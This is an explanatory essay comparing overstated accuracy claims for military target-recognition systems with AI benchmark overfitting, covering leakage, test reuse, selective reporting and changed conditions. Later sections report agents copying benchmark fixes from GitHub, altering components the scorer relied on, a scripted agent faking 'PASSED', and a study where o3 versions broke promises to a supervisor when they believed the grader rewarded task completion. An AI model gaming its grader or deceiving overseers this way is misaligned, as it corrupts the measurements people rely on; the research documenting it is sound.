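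Some military systems have worked in the field. Meduza reports that both sides in Ukraine have used machine vision at scale to lock onto a target in the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen it. Such wide use suggests that commanders find the technology worthwhile, but it doesn't show how often the technology succeeds. Following a chosen object is also easier than deciding which of several objects is a tank. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who interviewed members of the Ukrainian armed forces, concluded in August 2026 that drone autonomy was improving but still required significant involvement from pilots.

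Another success came from using AI to relay intelligence faster. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, testified that his staff used AI to pass intelligence about Iranian threats to aircrews in two or three seconds, instead of 20 to 30 minutes. Conley said the command had data indicating that this had saved many aircraft. Even if he was right, this is not evidence of whether software can tell a tank from a truck.

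### Why the reports give no rate of overstatement

Showing that one company exaggerated takes its claim and a matching independent test. Calculating how often developers exaggerate takes many such pairs:

rate of overstatement = claims that independent tests contradicted ÷ claims independently tested

News reports give neither number, and they cover some outcomes more than others. Suppose 20 of 100 developers had overstated their recognizers' accuracy, and journalists reported half of those cases but only one in ten of the rest. Readers would see 10 exaggerated claims and 8 sound ones, and might conclude that more than half of developers exaggerate, rather than one in five. Companies that publicize only their best flights make exaggeration seem less common, and secrecy hides both good and bad results.

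Counting articles overstates the amount of independent evidence. InternetUA took its account of the Swedish drone from another Ukrainian site, which had taken it from TechRadar, where Amir's article appeared, so the three reports are closer to one observation than to three. Official remarks can also be unrepresentative, since an official may cite a failure to argue for better data or a success to defend a program before Congress.

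Simpson's story and the Maven figures show that large drops in performance can happen in military machine-learning systems, but not how common they are. Steckler recommends that the Pentagon invest in testing environments and in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Steckler also warns against gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity, a current concern after the 2025 cuts to its test office. Such tests could show the Pentagon how often developers overstate the performance of the systems it buys, if testers recorded each developer's claim before they knew the score. Outsiders could work this out too only if the Pentagon published the claims and test conditions along with the results.

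## How far the comparison with AI benchmark overfitting holds

Developers of general AI models face a complaint much like the one against makers of target recognizers. Critics say that some scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, have risen without a matching rise in ability. Researchers call this benchmark overfitting. A recognizer that excels on its home range looks like an early case of it, though how closely the two compare depends on which of four ways the benchmark score was inflated.

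| Cause | In an AI benchmark | Nearest counterpart in range testing |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The model met test questions or answers in training | The training images show the same vehicles and ground as the test |
| Test reuse | Developers keep adjusting a model to one test set | A company gets several attempts at the same "blind" data |
| Selective reporting | A company tries many versions and publishes the best score | A company or test agency reports its best trials |
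| Changed conditions | Users' tasks differ from the benchmark's | The site, target, weather or viewing angle differs from the test's |

### Test answers in the training data

The text used to train language models may include benchmark questions and their answers. Measuring how much this raises their scores requires a new test that is as hard as the old one but that no model has seen. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built such a test, GSM1k, to compare with GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems with similar numbers of steps and similar sizes of answer to those in GSM8k.

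Several checks suggested that the new and old problems were equally hard. When the researchers mixed one new problem with four old ones, people picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones. Two language models that had not seen GSM8k scored about the same on both sets.

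Some other models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percent. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text, which suggests they had memorized part of it. But the leading models showed little or no drop, and even models that had memorized some problems could do arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6 percent, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

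Audits of coding benchmarks in 2026 found plenty of leakage, though its effect on scores was harder to measure. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems whose fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes getting models from three developers to reproduce original fixes or exact details of some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. If all 31 successes came from leaked knowledge, they added about 6 percentage points to the score.

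*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports clear signs of leakage on more than 65 percent of the same benchmark's tasks for each model, and recall of the fix or the tests on more than 18 percent. But a model that has seen an answer might have solved the task without it. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared benchmark tasks with similar bug fixes from the same software projects but outside the benchmark. GPT-4.1 had to guess from a description which files needed changing. Across 100 pairs, it succeeded on 71 percent of the benchmark tasks and 61 percent of the others, but the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −3 to +23 points. The model may also have seen the other bug fixes in training, which would make any effect of leakage look smaller.

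Copying during a test leaves clearer evidence. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model copied fixes word for word from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of 731 tasks. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those 351. The other 114 make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. They also cite another team's repair of the benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Random variation between runs would probably have produced more even numbers.

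The repeated vehicles and ground in the standard MSTAR test are a similar weakness, as was TRW's advance knowledge of the objects in the 1997 flight. But range testing has no close equivalent of a model absorbing answers from the web without its developer noticing. A recognizer's developer usually chooses the training images and can list them, so auditors can check the records for overlap with the test images. A missile's seeker also can't look up the answer in flight, so only the people around it can get help during a test, as Aquila's crews did from a contractor's technicians.

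### Tuning to the same test

Even if no answers leak, developers can submit to the same test repeatedly and keep whatever raises the score. Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, makes it possible to measure this effect by dividing a hidden test set in two. Competitors see their score on the public part during the competition, but the private part decides the final ranking. If they are only tuning to the public part, their public scores will rise while their private scores won't.

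Researchers who surveyed 120 Kaggle competitions in 2019 found little sign of overfitting. They looked most closely at four competitions, which each had about 6,000 to 35,000 submissions. In all four, scores on the public and private parts of the test set stayed close together. Even among the top tenth of submissions, they typically differed by about one percentage point at most. Most competitions split their test examples at random, so harder private examples were unlikely to have distorted the comparison.

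Five of the 34 competitions the researchers analyzed by accuracy had larger gaps. One had a faulty split, and the other four had test sets that were small in some respect. One test set held about 4,000 recordings, but from only seven people. The researchers suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting.

Other accounts of Kaggle seem more pessimistic. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics competition in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score and led the public ranking, but finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) warns that competitors can easily overfit the public leaderboard. Both accounts are compatible with the survey, because a tiny loss of accuracy can drop a team several places when the top teams are nearly tied, and *Kaggle Chronicles* takes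 some of its examples from the competitions that had the largest gaps.

A company can tune its algorithm to a range by flying, changing the algorithm and flying again over the same targets. It gets far fewer tries than a Kaggle team, which limits the tuning. But range tests look more like the exceptions in the survey than the typical competition. The public MSTAR set has the same problem as the recordings from seven people, because its 17,096 target images show only 23 objects. The survey is therefore weak evidence that tuning to a range is harmless.

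Some AI tests are just as small. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organizers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had counted about 10,000 reported scores on the same 100 private tasks. The organizers acknowledged the risk that developers were overfitting to these tasks without ever seeing them.

### Choosing which result to report

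Visitors to Chatbot Arena put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million of these contests and found that a few companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the rating they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

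The researchers entered two identical copies of their own model to test how much a second try could raise the best rating. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was due to chance, but a company could have published the copy with the higher rating. With 27 identical copies and independent errors of that size, the best rating would on average be about 22 points too high.

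Meta's versions presumably differed from one another, so choosing the highest-rated one may also have picked a better model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* doesn't settle how much this selection raises scores in practice. In one place it puts the simulated gain at about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another at about 50 points from 20. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, but their rivalry with Meta could hardly have affected votes on two identical models.

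Luck matters less when the versions are closely related. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that picking the best of 27 related versions is equivalent to picking the best of between 5 and 19 unrelated ones, depending on how alike the related versions are. They also examined 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to rule out chance, even assuming each company had tried only one version.

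Developers of recognizers can also choose among versions, as the Lincoln Laboratory team openly did. This is easy with recorded images but expensive when every trial requires a flight. The military record has more examples of people choosing among results than among versions. For example, TRW did not use some target signals, and the Army left out some scout helicopter detections.

### A test unlike the real task

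ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired the same kind of paid workers to check the labels. Models from the previous decade lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new images, with the best falling from 83 to 72 percent.

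They separated the possible causes by splitting the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − accuracy on all images like the old ones) + (accuracy on all images like the old ones − accuracy on all images like the new ones) + (accuracy on all images like the new ones − new score)

The last part is chance variation in which new images were drawn, and with 10,000 of them it should be no more than about one point. The first part is what developers gained by tuning to the old test. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If tuning had caused the drop, later models, which had been tuned more, should have gained less on the new images than on the old.

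That left the middle part, a difference between the images themselves. To see how much the choice of images mattered, the researchers assembled three test sets from the same pool of correctly labeled photographs. They varied only how many of the workers had to agree that a photograph showed the object in its label:

| How the researchers chose the images | Average agreement | Average change from the old score |
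|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of the selection procedure therefore changed scores by 14 points. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had caused a similar drop in every model's score, because a uniform drop would not show up when comparing earlier and later models. But their evidence favors changed conditions as the main cause.

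Changed conditions are the closest match between the two fields, since the critics' complaints about ranges, targets, weather and viewing angles all concern them. The comparison also weakens the critics' inference that a recognizer that does worse on a second range was tuned to the first, because the second range may simply be harder. Recht and colleagues tried to keep everything the same when they collected new test photographs, and accuracy still fell by 11 points or more. Two test ranges will differ much more than two batches of photographs from one website.

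### When scores fall but the ranking holds

The order of the ImageNet models hardly changed on the new images. A simple formula predicted the new accuracy from the old:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

By this formula, models that scored 80 and 70 percent on the old test would score about 69 and 58 percent on the new one. The old scores overstated accuracy on new images, but the better model still had the higher score. If the same were true of target recognizers, a buyer could choose the right supplier from a competition on an easy range even though every advertised success rate was too high.

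Recht and colleagues offered a possible explanation in which every model has a single level of skill and every image a level of difficulty:

accuracy = Φ((skill − average difficulty) ÷ √(spread of difficulty² + 1))

Here Φ uses the normal distribution to convert its input into a probability. Suppose two models have skills of 2.4 and 1.8, and the spread of difficulty is 1. If the average difficulty rises from 0 to 1.5, the first model's accuracy falls from 96 to 74 percent and the second's from 90 to 58 percent. Their ranking can never change, because the model with more skill does better at any level of difficulty.

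The ranking of recognizers can change with the setting if they rely on different clues. In Shaya's experiment, the network that saw the whole image beat the vehicle-only network in familiar scenes but lost to it in new ones. Leakage can also distort a ranking, because it helps only the models whose training data included the test answers. The stable ranking on ImageNet gives some reason to expect rankings to hold under small changes in conditions, but it doesn't justify relying on a ranking from a desert range in a European forest.

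Someone choosing between two chatbots may only want to know which is better, but a military buyer also needs to know the actual recognition and false alarm rates. An army needs those rates to decide how many missiles to buy and whether its crews can handle the false alarms.

### Few trials, an enemy and secret results

The new ImageNet test had 10,000 images, while Assault Breaker's main series had 14 missile flights. If a weapon succeeded in 7 of 14 independent flights, the 95 percent interval for its true success rate would run from 23 to 77 percent. That is too wide to detect an 11-point drop, which the ImageNet researchers could measure easily. Range testers also can't rerun every older weapon on a new set of targets, as Recht and colleagues did with a decade of models.

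An enemy deliberately widens the gap between test and use by hiding its tanks and changing its tactics once it learns what a seeker looks for. The people who took the ImageNet photographs were not trying to fool anyone. In tests of AI agents, though, the closest thing to an adversary can be the agent itself. Dan and colleagues found that the original SWE-Bench Pro scoring gave full marks to a scripted agent that fixed nothing and replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". When internet access was blocked, some real agents altered stored software components that the scoring program relied on. A missile can't change how a range scores it, but contractors' representatives did argue over Aquila's scores.

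Wrong answer keys can also make benchmarks understate ability. This is less likely on a test range, where testers know where they placed the tanks. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4 percent), or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. Most of the faults were tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Some of those faults lower scores, and others let incomplete solutions pass.

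Outsiders can study benchmark overfitting across thousands of submissions because the scores are public. Nobody outside the government can do the same for the infrared Maverick, whose success rates are classified. AI companies, however, often don't disclose their training data or how many versions they tried, so Yang and Chen could only calculate how many hidden attempts a published lead would survive.

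### Models that try to please the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a cause of misleading scores that lies in the model itself. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the degree that the model represents its grader (whatever judges its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because pleasing the grader and doing what the developer wants usually lead to the same behavior.

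The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which a grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task.

The experiment used versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. This is good evidence that the later version's honesty depended on what it believed about the grader. The experiment doesn't show how often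 released models, which have had safety training, behave this way.

Older recognizers have no counterpart to this. A template matcher compares pixels and doesn't represent a scorer, so it has no beliefs about one for an experimenter to change. Højmark and colleagues mention a closer parallel, a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. The classifier had learned a shortcut, as a target recognizer does when it identifies a vehicle by the grass around it.

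Testers can expose this kind of shortcut by moving the vehicle to different ground, and developers may be able to remove it with more varied training images. Either step may fail against reward-seeking, because the model may infer what the new test rewards and score well on it too.

The people in range tests did respond to being watched or judged. Aquila's operators changed how they flew once they knew nobody was tracking the drone. A weapon that uses a large AI model to plan its mission, as Scout AI's does, could in principle have both problems, but the o3 experiments can't show whether any weapon has them.

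### What the remedies cost

Testers in both fields withhold some test data from developers. This takes little work when the data already exist, but developers learn something about the hidden set from every reported score, and outsiders can't check its questions for errors. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private and promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if models mastered it. The Air Force went further than most AI developers by planning separate ranges for Maverick training and testing.

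Fresh tests take more work. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,108 problems but kept only 1,205, because many failed a check or did not match the old set closely enough. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review, about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the last audit had flagged. Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped 480 of the original 731 tasks, leaving 642. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4 percent of those, so the cleaned test can measure little further progress by the best models.

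*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 coding tasks that working engineers wrote from scratch, 76 of them held out. Writing new tasks avoids leaks but leaves AI testing with smaller samples, a problem military testing also has. If a model solved half of the 76 held-out tasks, its score would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Testing a weapon in each new set of conditions takes more flights, vehicles and range time, although the Pentagon's test office estimates that operational testing is on average a small part of acquisition costs.

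An easier precaution is to screen for memorized answers. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful solutions with the original ones and found much less similarity than memorization would produce, but noted that this could not prove the absence of leakage. It also reports that Anthropic excluded tasks with signs of memorization from the headline scores for its Opus 4.7 model. Excluding trials can correct a score in this way, but readers need to know the rule used. Radar researchers can run a similar check without a flight by blacking out the vehicle in the image and seeing whether a network can still name it.

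Independent evaluators need money, access and some distance from the developers. OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 suspect tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but it was auditing a test on which its own models competed. It had recommended the benchmark five months earlier and withdrew the recommendation after the audit. By then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Pentagon's test office has legal authority that no AI evaluator in these examples had, but it lost much of its staff in 2025.

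Selective reporting may be the easiest of the four causes to fix. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and suggest limiting each company to, for example, three versions at a time. Companies would lose some freedom to experiment in private, but nobody would have to write new questions. A military test office could adopt the same rule by listing every trial and explaining why it left any out of the results, although for classified programs only readers with clearance would benefit.
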